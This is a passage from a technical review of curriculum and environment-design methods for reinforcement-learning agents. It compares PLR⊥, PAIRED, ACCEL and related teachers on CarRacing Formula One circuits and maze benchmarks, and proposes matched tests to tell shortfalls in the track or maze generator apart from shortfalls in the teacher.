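3. The student drives a candidate track without learning from it. If $X$ is the set of state-action pairs $x$ from that drive and $p$ is the fitted model, the track's novelty is

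$$\text{Novelty}=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\log p(x)$$

4. The teacher turns the novelty and regret scores into two sets of replay probabilities, $P_N$ and $P_R$, and replays tracks with probability $\alpha P_N+(1-\alpha)P_R$.

Teoh and colleagues added this to PLR⊥ and called the result PLR-CENIE. They trained five students per method for about 5.5 million actions and tested them on all twenty circuits. They also tested novelty alone ($\alpha=1$) and DIPLR, from *Generalization through Diversity*. DIPLR favours tracks where the student behaves most differently from how it behaves on the tracks already stored.

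| Method | Jiang and colleagues, mean | Teoh and colleagues, mean | China | USA | Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 341 ± 22 | 214 ± 115 | −35 | 173 | 80 |
| PAIRED | 19 ± 15 | 105 ± 132 | −71 | 2 | 34 |
| PLR⊥ | 534 ± 7 | 392 ± 28 | −23 | 155 | 139 |
| Novelty alone | not tested | 465 ± 42 | 281 | 363 | 476 |
| DIPLR | not tested | 499 ± 20 | 93 | 191 | 369 |
| PLR-CENIE | not tested | 553 ± 32 | 278 | 416 | 641 |

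The last three columns come from Teoh and colleagues' experiment. PLR-CENIE beats their own PLR⊥ by 161 points on average and by 502 in Monaco. Both methods draw fresh tracks from the same random twelve-point generator and differ only in which ones they replay. Better-chosen tracks from the same design space removed most of the PLR⊥ students' trouble in Monaco, so most of that trouble came from which of the possible tracks they practised on. PLR-CENIE also gains 301 points in Shanghai and 261 in Texas, two of the hardest circuits, and loses to PLR⊥ only in Russia.

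The scores of PLR⊥ itself are harder to explain, because it averages 534 in one experiment and 392 in the other, a difference several times larger than the reported errors. DR's scores differ by almost as much, but its error in the second experiment is so large that chance could explain the difference. Different settings may have contributed to the gap for PLR⊥. Teoh and colleagues describe a replay rule based on the rank of each track's score, whereas Jiang and colleagues based the replay probability in CarRacing on the score itself. Since two teams using nominally the same method and generator got averages that differ by 142 points, an unexplained shortfall of that size on the circuits is weak evidence about the generator. For the same reason, PLR-CENIE's 553 does not establish an improvement over the 534 that PLR⊥ reached in 2021.

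Scores on single circuits also vary between studies. *Generalization through Diversity* describes DR as near-optimal on the copy of Monza, but DR students average only 461 there in Jiang and colleagues' results and 267 in Teoh and colleagues'. The description may partly reflect a lenient standard, since that paper's summary scores treat 800 points as full marks, but 461 is still well below 800.

The mean of the best average scores on each circuit, across all methods in both experiments, is 628. This includes AttentionAgent, and it is somewhat inflated because it uses only the top score for each circuit. Every agent behind that figure trained on roads built from twelve points. DR's mean in 2021 was 341, so the twelve-point limit cannot explain nearly 290 points of its shortfall. The cause of the rest cannot be determined from this figure. PLR-CENIE still leaves between a quarter and nearly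 half of the road undriven, which could be due to difficulty, too little training or a fixed regularity.

Other researchers have also used the circuits to compare teachers. *CLUTR* (2022) tests a teacher that works with a learned representation of tracks, *Diversity Induced Environment Design via Self-Play* (2023) tests one that keeps a diverse store of tracks, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tests an improved version of PAIRED. All three keep the limit of twelve control points. Such comparisons can show that one teacher uses the design space better than another. Researchers would have to hold the teacher fixed and change the generator to measure how much the design space itself lowers agents' performance.

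### Direction and starting point

Jiang and colleagues state their rule for the car's starting point and direction only for generated tracks. Their code is public, so a reader could check whether the Formula One test uses the same rule by looking at the order in which the code stores and drives the circuits.

If it does, a student that is slightly worse at right bends is favoured on the circuits just as it was in training, and the benchmark cannot expose the weakness. The same applies to the starting point. A student that can handle only the kind of road it usually finds at the start would keep that advantage on the circuits if their roads at 0° look similar.

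If the cars instead follow the real racing direction, the benchmark already contains a rough test for a habit of turning left. Only three of the twenty circuits, those in Brazil, Singapore and Texas, run counterclockwise in real races, and a student with that habit should do relatively well on them. All three allow 2,000 steps. PLR⊥ averages 467 on them and 568 on the other seven circuits with that limit, while DR averages 303 on the three and 376 on the seven. These results show no sign of the habit, but three circuits are too few to rule it out, and they may be harder than the others.

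There is also a limit to how much the direction could matter. Treat a circuit as a series of 90° bends, and let $q_L$ and $q_R$ be the chances that the student leaves the road for good at a left and at a right bend. A counterclockwise lap has exactly four more left bends than right bends, and a clockwise lap has four more right bends. The chances of finishing the lap in the two directions therefore satisfy

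$$\frac{P_{\text{clockwise}}}{P_{\text{counterclockwise}}}=\left(\frac{1-q_R}{1-q_L}\right)^4$$

The total number of bends cancels out of the ratio of clockwise to counterclockwise completion rates. If a student fails at 1% of left bends and 4% of right bends, that ratio is $(0.96/0.99)^4\approx0.88$, so a student that finishes 64% of its laps counterclockwise would finish about 57% clockwise. Even a fourfold difference in error rates has only a modest effect, and the effect is the same on a winding circuit as on a simple one. Direction could explain the loss of half a lap only if the student were very bad at right bends, but then it would also do badly on the generated tracks, most of which have right bends too.

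### Matched tests

A matched test changes one property of a circuit and keeps as much as possible of the rest. The same students drive both versions, so differences in skill between students cancel out. Here is a possible set of tests for each circuit:

| Version of the circuit | What stays the same | What a clear change in return would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored, with the bends in their original order | Length, sharpness and order of the bends | The student handles left and right bends unequally |
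| Driven in reverse | Length and sharpness of the bends | Left and right bends differ for the student, or the order of the bends matters |
| Mirrored and driven in reverse | Length, sharpness, and the surplus of left or right turns | The order of the bends matters, for example a hairpin after a long straight |
| Started elsewhere | The whole road and the direction | One place near the original start traps the car |
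| Cut into pieces of training length | Every bend | If coverage rises to the level on generated tracks, long laps caused the drop |
| Rebuilt with twelve points | The rough shape | If return rises, the lost detail was costing points |

Mirroring a road turns a counterclockwise lap into a clockwise one. If the game then sends the car counterclockwise again, the car still meets more left turns than right, and the test measures only the effect of changing the order of the bends. The tester therefore has to set the driving direction as well as mirror the road.

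The first three versions work best together with the original. Let $O$, $M$, $R$ and $B$ be the average returns on the original, the mirrored circuit, the reversed circuit and the one that is both mirrored and reversed. If the original runs counterclockwise, $O$ and $B$ have a surplus of left turns, while $M$ and $R$ have a surplus of right turns. Each pair contains both orders of the bends, so the effect of the surplus is

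$$\frac{(O+B)-(M+R)}{2}$$

A value near zero would mean that the constant direction in training did little harm. A clearly positive value would be direct evidence that students rely on a regularity of the generator, because the four versions have the same length and equally sharp bends.

Testing from a different starting point would be most useful for AttentionAgent, which covers less than 1% of the road in Texas. If it drives well when started half a lap further on, a single place near the original start caused its score of −192. If it fails wherever it starts, the problem is broader.

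For the cut circuits, the tester can start the car at several places and limit each attempt to the length of a typical training track, so that the attempts together cover the whole circuit. Otherwise, a difficult corner near the end of the lap hardly affects the score of a student that never gets that far.

The rebuilt circuit is the least conclusive comparison, because a twelve-point copy of a real circuit has fewer bends and is easier to drive. A rise in return would not show whether the missing bends were unfamiliar or just difficult. Jiang notes that Bézier curves can in principle draw any closed curve, so the same program could generate tracks from, say, 24 points. To help separate the two explanations, one group of students could train on twelve-point tracks and another on 24-point tracks for the same number of steps, and both could then drive the unaltered circuits. If the second group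 does much better, the first group's training tracks had too little variety. If both do equally badly, the circuits are probably hard for this network and amount of training. The 24-point tracks may also give more practice on difficult bends, so to isolate the effect of variety, the tester would have to choose tracks for the two groups that are equally long and have equally sharp bends.

Jiang and colleagues did not run any of these tests on race tracks. Teoh and colleagues report returns on the twenty circuits in their original form. The closest published comparison is in Jiang and colleagues' mazes, where Labyrinth is a spiral and Labyrinth2 is the same spiral rotated. The rotation keeps the walls and the length of the route but changes the compass direction that the student observes. On a scale from 0 to 1, DR students average 0.2 on both versions and PLR⊥ students average 0.5 and 0.6,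 with standard errors of 0.1. These students show no sign of relying on the maze's orientation, but the random mazes, unlike the race tracks, did not favour any orientation.

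## A learned track generator that drifts to easy tracks

PAIRED and DR both build their tracks from twelve control points, but PAIRED's students average 19 points on the Formula One circuits, while DR's average 341. PAIRED's adversary drifted to a small, easy part of the design space, and the protagonist failed to learn even the tracks in that part.

### How the tracks become simpler

The adversary's reward is the gap between the two students' returns, which should lead it to build harder tracks as the protagonist improves. In the CarRacing experiment of Jiang and colleagues, it instead drifted toward easier tracks.

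1. Both students have the same network and learning algorithm and drive the same tracks. As *CLUTR* points out, they differ only in their random initial weights, but this is enough to make one of them slightly better on some tracks.
2. The adversary finds tracks on which the antagonist happens to be ahead and builds more of them.
3. The antagonist keeps improving. The protagonist's return levels off and stays below the antagonist's for the rest of training.
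4. The adversary turns to very simple tracks. Their complexity falls steeply after about 2 million of the 5 million training actions.
5. The protagonist does not learn to drive these either, so the gap stays open and the adversary has no reason to build anything else.

Easy tracks give the adversary a high reward because the antagonist's return limits how far it can outscore the protagonist. Suppose the protagonist gets about 100 points on every track. The adversary's reward is then about 400 on a winding track where the antagonist gets 500 points, and about 800 on a round track where the antagonist gets 900.

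The adversary correctly identifies the round track as a high-regret track in this example. A good driver would get at least 900 points on it, so the protagonist's true regret there is at least 800, and a perfect regret-maximising teacher might choose the same track. PAIRED's guarantee applies only at equilibrium, where the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every track. To reach equilibrium, the protagonist has to learn from the tracks where it scores lower than the antagonist, and it didn't learn from them in CarRacing.

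After 5 million actions, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily, and it could no longer drive the original CarRacing tracks.

A large gap is therefore a poor sign that a track is useful for training. It may reflect a quirk of one student, as *CLUTR* notes. CLUTR's teacher produced smaller gaps than PAIRED's adversary did, and its students drove better on the circuits.

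### Replaying older tracks

REPAIRED keeps the adversary but, like PLR⊥, trains the students only on replayed tracks. Each student has its own store of tracks to replay. The adversary still learns from the difference between the students' returns on each new track, which may then be added to the stores.

This makes the students' training depend less on the tracks the adversary currently builds. In CarRacing, 70% of the replay probability depends on how long ago the student last drove a track, and 30% on the track's score. A varied track from early in training can come back long after the adversary has stopped building similar ones, if it is still in the store. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, but their sample tracks from REPAIRED are visibly more complex than PAIRED's. Replay may not be the only cause, because REPAIRED's adversary also received a small bonus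 for varying its choices, which PAIRED's did not.

REPAIRED averages 293 on the circuits, far above PAIRED but below DR. Its store can hold only tracks the adversary has built, whereas DR supplies a new random track for every attempt, occasionally with a hairpin. PLR⊥ fills its store from the random generator and averages 534, which supports this explanation. But REPAIRED scores tracks by the best return so far and PLR⊥ by positive value loss, so the source of the tracks may not account for the whole 241-point difference.

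REPAIRED's deficit against DR is less certain. REPAIRED scores lower on 19 of the 20 circuits, but the average difference of 48 points is about 1.7 times its standard error. Jiang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning may not be an effective way to train PAIRED's teacher.

### Stabilising the learned teacher

Two years later, *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, by Mediratta and colleagues, identified two problems and showed that the learned teacher could do much better.

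The first is *entropy collapse*. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy of a choice among 100 grid cells is about 4.6 nats if all cells are equally likely and 0 if the policy always picks the same one. The adversary makes twelve such choices and gets a single reward after both students have driven the track, so it receives little information about which control points helped. The students also keep changing. The adversary may therefore settle on a narrow set of designs before it has explored the alternatives.

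The other problem is that the protagonist falls behind the antagonist, as in CarRacing. Mediratta and colleagues regard this as a failure of exploration, in which the protagonist never tries the higher-reward behaviour that the antagonist has already found.

They tested two remedies in CarRacing. One is an entropy bonus, which adds $c_H H(\pi)$ to the learning algorithm's objective. They set $c_H$ to 0.1 for the adversary and 0.05 for both students. Jiang and colleagues had tried values only up to 0.01 for the adversary, and had left the students' bonus at zero because a nonzero bonus tended to hurt performance in their tuning runs, which used DR.

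The other remedy is *behavioural cloning*, in which one student learns to imitate the other. It adds a penalty to the protagonist's loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_P=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+c_K\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_P)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss of PPO, the learning algorithm that all the players use. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both students give the same probabilities to every action and grows as their probabilities differ more. The average is over situations from the protagonist's own driving, so the antagonist in effect demonstrates what to do in the situations the protagonist reaches. In CarRacing, $c_K$ is 0.5, and the penalty applies once every 10 updates. In two-way cloning, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

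Mediratta and colleagues trained ten students per version, each from a different random seed, and tested each student ten times on every circuit.

| Method | Mean return, 20 circuits (± standard error) | China | USA | Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 ± 15 | −101 | −119 | −28 |
| PAIRED, one-way cloning | 129 ± 12 | −68 | 29 | 99 |
| PAIRED, two-way cloning | 220 ± 23 | 117 | 185 | 182 |
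| PAIRED, entropy bonus | 498 ± 6 | 180 | 325 | 356 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 ± 12 | 113 | 294 | 310 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 ± 7 | 512 | 668 | 605 |
| PLR⊥ | 531 ± 7 | 228 | 381 | 486 |

The circuit scores for plain PAIRED and PLR⊥ match those from 2021, so they apparently come from the same runs. The scores average 26 and 531, slightly different from the 19 and 534 that Jiang and colleagues published.

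With the entropy bonus and two-way cloning, PAIRED beats PLR⊥ on every circuit except Mexico. Its tracks also have sharper turns than plain PAIRED's. Mediratta and colleagues tuned their settings on the same three circuits as Jiang and colleagues, but the average on the other seventeen is still 639. This single method therefore beats the 628 obtained by picking the best method for each circuit in the two experiments compared earlier. It also beats DR's 2021 average by 300 points without an extra control point.

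The entropy bonus alone accounts for most of the improvement. The adversary and both students received it, so it's unclear from the scores whether more varied tracks or more exploratory driving helped more. The effect of cloning is harder to explain, because adding one-way cloning to the bonus lowers the average by 112 points, while adding two-way cloning raises it by 143. The settings listed for cloning also include smaller entropy bonuses, so cloning may not be the only cause of these differences.

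Changing the adversary's reward can help as well. *CLUTR* tests a *flexible* version of regret, which subtracts the two students' average return from the return of whichever student did better. If their returns are $a$ and $b$, the adversary earns

$$\max(a,b)-\frac{a+b}{2}=\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

With flexible regret, the adversary gains when either student leads. Under the original reward, it is penalized for tracks on which the protagonist leads, so it learns to avoid them. The percentages in *CLUTR* imply that PAIRED with flexible regret averages roughly 255 on the circuits after only 2 million actions.

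The study's own teacher scores higher still, about 465. It chooses a whole track at once, as a point in a compressed representation that a neural network learned from a million random tracks. Letting regret training change the network's decoder, which turns points into tracks, lowered the score by 29% under the original reward and by 10% under the flexible one. Keeping the decoder fixed may keep the teacher's tracks closer in variety to the random generator's.

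These remedies have not made learned teachers reliable in general. In mazes with 25 wall blocks, Mediratta and colleagues got their best result by combining the entropy bonus with one-way cloning. Agents trained this way solved 59% of test mazes, compared with 24% for plain PAIRED and 64% for PLR⊥. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked better without cloning. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that learned teachers with these remedies still tend to do worse than replay methods. They also still saw reduced variety in the levels of existing learned generators, although a high entropy bonus can lessen the problem. Their own generator builds each level while the student explores it, so the teacher gets feedback on individual parts of the level instead of one reward at the end.

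### Telling a narrow teacher from a fixed regularity

Testing on fresh random tracks from the full generator can distinguish PAIRED's protagonist from a policy that relies on a fixed regularity. The protagonist fails on tracks inside the design space, whereas the other policy can fail only on tracks outside it.

For a fair test, the tester would draw twelve cells at random from the adversary's grid, so that the adversary could have built every test track. The same students would also drive the adversary's latest tracks and the Formula One circuits.

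| What the student has learned | Adversary's latest tracks | Random tracks from the full generator | Formula One circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drive, with the help of a fixed regularity | High return | High return | Low return |
| To drive only the kind of track the adversary now builds | High return | Low return | Low return |
| Hardly anything | Low return | Low return | Low return |

PAIRED's protagonist belongs in the last row because it does badly on both the adversary's simple tracks and the circuits. It also fails on the original CarRacing tracks, which come from a different generator but are easier than random Bézier tracks, so it is unlikely to do well on the random ones.

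The antagonist might belong in the middle row. It drives the simple tracks well, but it could do so on a round track driven counterclockwise just by steering gently left, a habit that would fail on most tracks in the design space. In effect, the narrow teacher has taken a common feature of the generator's tracks and made it true of every track the student now sees. Jiang and colleagues tested only the protagonist on new tracks, so it is unknown whether the antagonist had learned such a habit.

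A second way to separate the two failures is to keep the generator and change the teacher, because choosing better tracks from the same design space cannot correct reliance on a regularity that all those tracks share. Mediratta and colleagues kept the twelve-point design space and raised the average score from 26 to 641 by changing how the adversary and students learn. A limit in the design space therefore did not cause the 615-point shortfall.

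The random-track test would be most informative for these improved students, which cover between 64% and 84% of the road on the circuits. Hairpins are rare on random tracks, so the tester should also report returns on the random tracks with the sharpest bends. If the students leave a similar share of the road undriven on those tracks, they still have more to learn about driving tracks within the design space. If they cover nearly all of the road, the shortfall on the circuits must come from longer laps, bends that the generator cannot draw, or a regularity that all the generator's tracks share.

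## Mazes built from a fixed budget of wall blocks

The race-track experiments described so far all keep the limit of twelve control points, so they don't measure how much that limit reduces a student's performance. Maze experiments offer some evidence about the effect of such a limit. Jiang and colleagues trained one group of students on mazes with at most 25 wall blocks and another on mazes with at most 50, then tested both groups on mazes, most of them designed by humans.

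### How the generator builds a maze

Each maze is a 15×15 grid with a solid wall around the edge, which leaves an interior of 13×13, or 169 cells. The teacher starts with an empty interior and places one wall block at a time until its budget of 25 or 50 placements runs out. Placing a block on a cell that already has one changes nothing but still uses up a placement. Finally, the teacher places the agent and the goal. If it picks a cell with a block, the program moves the agent or goal to a random empty cell. DR and the PLR methods choose every cell at random.

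The student observes the 7×7 cells in front of it and the direction it faces. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. Unlike the driving students, it has a memory, so it can in principle keep track of which branches it has already tried. It receives a reward of $1-T/250$ if it reaches the goal after $T$ steps, and 0 if it has not reached it after 250 steps.

With $B$ random placements, a given cell stays empty with probability $(168/169)^B$. The expected number of distinct blocks is therefore

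$$169\left[1-\left(\frac{168}{169}\right)^{B}\right]$$

A budget of 25 yields about 23 wall blocks, or 14% of the interior, and a budget of 50 yields about 43, or 26%. Most of these mazes are open rooms with scattered obstacles.

A typical puzzle-book maze needs many more blocks. Suppose it fills the same 13×13 interior with corridors one cell wide and no loops. Every second cell in each direction is then a junction, a bend or a dead end, which makes 7×7 = 49 such cells. Joining them without loops takes 48 openings, so the maze has 97 open cells and 72 blocks, too many to build with 50 placements even if none repeats a location.

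That count applies to the test mazes only if they are as large as the training mazes. Jiang and colleagues show pictures of the test mazes but do not give their dimensions. An 11×11 branching maze needs only 50 blocks, but the generator always works on a 13×13 interior and would need at least 20 more blocks to wall off the unused strip. So the generator cannot produce a branching maze that fills either an 11×11 or a 13×13 grid.

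The budget also affects how often random placement produces the beginnings of a corridor. A straight wall of six blocks can lie in 208 places in the interior. Doubling the budget from 25 placements to 50 makes such walls nearly 60 times more common, from an average of about one per 1,200 mazes to about one per 21.

### Scores with 25 blocks

Jiang and colleagues trained ten students per method for 250 million steps. Two of their eight tests, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor, use programs that generate a new maze for each attempt. The other six are fixed designs. Maze and Maze2 are binary trees, in which a student has to back out of dead ends, and SixteenRooms is a grid of rooms joined by openings.

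| Test maze | DR | PAIRED | PLR | PLR⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

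The original caption labels these numbers as mean returns, but they are probably solve rates, the share of attempts in which the student reaches the goal. For a mean return to round to 1.0, the student would have to finish SixteenRooms in about 12 steps on average, which is hardly enough to cross several rooms.

DR students do well on test mazes made of rooms or a choice between corridors, but they never solve the two binary trees. Their score of 0.3 on PerfectMaze suggests that they can solve some branching mazes. PerfectMaze changes with every attempt, so the goal is sometimes close to the start. In a fixed maze the goal stays in the same place, and a student that habitually turns the wrong way at one junction can fail every time.

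PLR⊥ draws its mazes from the same random generator as DR, but it solves Maze in 60% of attempts, compared with 0% for DR. A student can therefore learn enough from 25-block mazes to solve Maze most of the time, despite the limits of the block budget. DR fails either because useful mazes rarely turn up or because the student learns too little from them when they do. Jiang and colleagues found that the average shortest route to the goal stays constant in DR's mazes but grows steadily during training in the mazes that PLR replays.

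Jiang and colleagues chose their settings by the students' returns on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, so these three were not fully held out. On the other five, DR still averages about 0.4 and PLR⊥ about 0.6. PAIRED scores below DR here, as it does on the circuits, but for a different reason. Its adversary does make the mazes more complex, but very slowly. After 250 million steps, both versions of PLR were well ahead of where PAIRED was after 3 billion.

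### Twice the blocks and twice the training

With 50 blocks and 500 million steps, DR and all the replay methods solved most of the test mazes almost every time. The exceptions were Maze and PerfectMaze, where the methods scored about the same. Jiang and colleagues concluded that random 50-block mazes have enough structure to make DR students robust, and that the setting was too easy for comparing teachers, so they used 25 blocks in their main experiment. The large gaps between methods in the table are therefore partly due to their choice of a sparse generator.

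Part of PAIRED's original advantage over DR may have come from its larger block budget, which let its adversary build denser mazes. According to Jiang and colleagues, the 2020 experiments that introduced PAIRED gave its adversary 50 blocks but used a DR baseline with 25. When they gave both methods 50, DR did better.

DR's improvement from 25 to 50 blocks may be partly due to training time, because the 50-block students also trained for twice as long. Jiang and colleagues don't report results for 25-block DR students after 500 million steps. They do report results for PLR⊥ students at that point, and their mean rose from 0.6 to 0.7 when training was doubled. If DR gained as little, it would still be far from solving most of the mazes, but it might improve at a different rate.

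Longer training is unlikely to be the main reason for DR's success with 50 blocks, because a later experiment got better results than the 25-block students of 2021 with more blocks and less training. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained DR students on mazes with a random number of blocks between 0 and 60. Their settings imply about 164 million training steps, a third fewer than the 25-block students had. On the eight mazes that the two experiments share, the 2022 students solved about 55% of attempts, compared with about 38% in 2021. On Maze, they solved 43%, compared with 0% in 2021.

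The evidence has weaknesses. Each method had only five students, the standard error on Maze is 23 percentage points, and PerfectMaze may have differed in size between the two experiments. Even so, this is the closest this literature comes to the missing race-track experiment, which would keep the teacher the same and change the generator. The average number of blocks changed little, from 23 to at most 30, but the spread widened. About one maze in six now had more than 50 blocks, which the 25-block generator could never produce.

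### Why random levels favour a compromise

Unlike PLR⊥, PLR also trains on fresh random mazes. Jiang and colleagues use a small payoff table to prove that this training can do harm. The version of the table below sets the largest payoff to 1, the share of levels from the regret-maximising teacher to one half, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ in their proof to 0.05. The names are added for illustration.

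| Policy | Structured maze A | Structured maze B | Every unstructured maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialise in B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise, leaning towards A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise, leaning towards B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The regret-maximising teacher picks A and B equally often, because the student has most to gain there. The random teacher picks any maze with equal probability, so if there are many unstructured mazes it nearly always picks one of those. The student's average return is then

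$$\text{specialising: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0\right)=0.25$$

$$\text{compromising: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times0.6+\tfrac12\times0\right)+\tfrac12\times0.3=0.30$$

The random teacher sometimes draws A or B too, which helps the specialists slightly, but compromising still earns more if there are more than eight unstructured mazes. The student therefore compromises. If it chooses at random between the two compromises, it earns 0.3 on average on A, where the best policy earns 1, so its regret is 0.7. A student that chose at random between the two specialisms would earn 0.5 on A and on B, and its highest regret would be 0.5. The student learns the policy with the higher maximum regret because half of its training rewards it for doing well on unstructured mazes.

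Without the random levels, the specialists earn 0.5 on average and the compromises 0.3, so the student specialises. Domain randomisation (DR) uses only random levels, on which the compromises earn 0.3 and the specialists almost nothing. A DR student that settles on a compromise has a regret of 1 on one of the structured mazes.

The numbers in the table were made up for a proof, not measured in mazes, but the pattern is plausible for sparse mazes. In an empty 13×13 room, a random start and a random goal are only about nine steps apart on average. A student that wanders through open space and looks around will often find the goal, so carefully searching every branch wastes time. The careful search is more useful in a binary tree, where wandering fails.

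The scores fit this account. With 25 blocks, PLR⊥ scores 0.6 and PLR 0.5 after the same number of steps, although PLR⊥ has learned from only half of them. After the same number of policy updates, PLR⊥ scores 0.7 and PLR 0.5, a difference Jiang and colleagues found statistically significant (p < 0.05). But the payoff example, like the rest of the theory, covers only levels inside the design space, so scores on human-designed mazes should improve only to the extent that those mazes require the same skills.

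### Following a wall

Jiang and colleagues observed that the PLR⊥ student solves mazes by an approximate right-hand rule, keeping a wall on its right as it moves. Parker-Holder and colleagues saw their successful students follow a left-hand rule. Neither rule has an advantage in random mazes, because the mirror image of any maze is just as likely as the maze itself, so chance presumably determines which rule a student learns.

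The rule works when all the walls connect to the outer wall and so form a single piece. A walker that keeps a hand on the wall then traces its whole outline. In a maze with one-cell corridors and no loops, that outline passes every open cell, so the walker eventually reaches the goal without needing to remember where it has been.

The wall-following rule can fail when some walls are detached from the outer wall. A walker that starts by following a detached wall circles it forever. A walker that starts at the outer wall never reaches a goal that touches only a detached wall, unless it sees the goal and leaves the outer wall.

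Random mazes are full of islands. A single block is an island if it does not touch the outer wall or any other block, even at a corner. There are 121 cells away from the outer wall, so the expected number of such blocks is

$$121\left[\left(\frac{161}{169}\right)^{B}-\left(\frac{160}{169}\right)^{B}\right]$$

or about five in a 25-block maze and three in a 50-block maze, on top of any islands made of several blocks. A strict wall-follower would often go round in circles during training. The students follow the rule only approximately, and the mazes that PLR⊥ replays may have longer connected walls than most. Either way, this habit does not exploit a fixed regularity of the generator.

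Wall-following exploits a regularity of the test set. Most of the hard test mazes are binary trees or simple spirals, which have no islands, probably because people who draw difficult mazes tend to draw long connected walls and dead ends. A student that follows a wall can therefore score as high on them as one that remembers the branches it has tried. Human-designed levels can contain a hidden shortcut, just as generated ones can, if their designers share a convention.

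A matched test could tell the two students apart. Removing one block between two corridors of a branching maze creates a loop around an island of wall. This may shorten the shortest route to the goal but can't lengthen it. If the goal touches only the island and can't be seen from the corridor around it, a student that searches systematically should still find it, while a wall-follower that starts at the outer wall will keep walking past. As a control, the tester could make the same opening but put the goal beside a wall still attached to the outer wall. A student that fails only when the goal is at the island relies on wall-following.

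### Editing mazes instead of drawing new ones

PLR⊥ relies on the random generator to produce useful mazes, while ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced, makes new mazes from the useful ones it already has.

1. It starts with empty rooms, or with random mazes in a second version.
2. The student trains on a stored maze.
3. The editor makes five random changes to that maze. Each change adds a block, removes one or moves the goal.
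4. The student plays the edited maze without learning from it.
5. If the estimated regret is high enough, the edited maze joins the store, where later rounds can edit it again.

The method assumes that a small edit changes a maze's regret only slightly, so edited copies of a high-regret maze tend to have high regret too. Complexity then accumulates over dozens of generations. Random placement would need hundreds of mazes to produce a six-block wall, but editing can build one block by block, as long as regret stays high at each step.

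Editing mazes may also protect against memorising. In one example from the paper, three mazes edited from the same earlier maze look almost identical from the starting position, but the goal lies in a different direction or an extra block closes one of the routes. A student cannot rely on its first view to choose a route, so it has to explore.

| Method | Mean solve rate, 12 test mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
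|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| DR | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| PLR⊥ | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| ACCEL, from random mazes | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| ACCEL, from empty rooms | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Parker-Holder and colleagues credit the PAIRED scores they report to the 2021 experiments, but these scores do not match the ones published there. The average over the eight shared mazes is 0.37 in one paper and 0.20 in the other. The scores on individual mazes are also uncertain, with standard errors of up to 0.26 on the maze called Maze.

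To test whether the edits caused the improvement, one experiment replaced ACCEL's editing step with the same number of fresh random mazes. After half the usual training, the mean fell from 0.79 to 0.58. This shows that edited mazes are more useful than random ones, but the comparison does not hold the design space fixed. The random generator stops at 60 blocks, while no such limit is given for the editor, and ACCEL's training mazes ended up with far more blocks than other methods' mazes. If edits can take a maze to 72 blocks, ACCEL can build the branching mazes that the generator cannot, so its advantage may come partly from a larger design space.

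Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested the students on much larger branching mazes of 51×51 cells. ACCEL solved 53% of attempts and PLR⊥ 25%, while the other methods failed. The students had trained on 15×15 mazes with 250 steps, and now had over 5,000. That is enough for a strict wall-follower to finish, so the length of the route alone doesn't explain the failures. If the mazes have one-cell corridors and no loops, the interior has 625 junctions, bends and dead ends, joined by 624 openings. A full tour passes each opening twice, which takes 2,496 steps forward and at most two turns at each of 1,248 arrivals, for a total of fewer than 5,000 steps. The ACCEL students must therefore have lost the wall, or turned back, in nearly half of their attempts. Small lapses that hardly matter in a 15×15 maze add up in a large one. On mazes of 101×101 cells, the two versions of ACCEL solved only 8%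 and 7% of attempts, and DR and PLR⊥ 4%.

The same paper reports scores on both fresh generated levels and a human-designed one, a comparison missing for the race tracks. The task is to cross a small room to a goal without touching lava, and the generator scatters up to 20 lava tiles at random. ACCEL's students solved 49% of random rooms with ten tiles and 35% of those with 20, but only 5% of attempts at LavaCrossing, a human-designed room in which a strip of lava with a single gap blocks the way. DR students fell from 23% on the 20-tile rooms to 5% on LavaCrossing. A strip across a small room takes fewer than 20 tiles, so the amount of lava probably doesn't explain the low scores. Random tiles seldom line up into a barrier, so the students may have had little practice at looking for the one gap. A barrier with one gap is also a hard problem in itself, and we can't tell from these scores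 which explanation is right.

### Testing on the worst generated levels

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object to any human-designed test set. They argue that a handful of hand-made levels is arbitrary, so scores on them are weak evidence of general performance. Such a set also does not test UED's central claim, that it trains students to cope with the worst solvable levels. The eight mazes of 2021 illustrate the first point, since several are variants of one another and the same rule solves most of the difficult ones.

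They propose to measure the worst cases directly:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels from the generator and keep only solvable ones in the sample.
2. Let the student play each level ten times.
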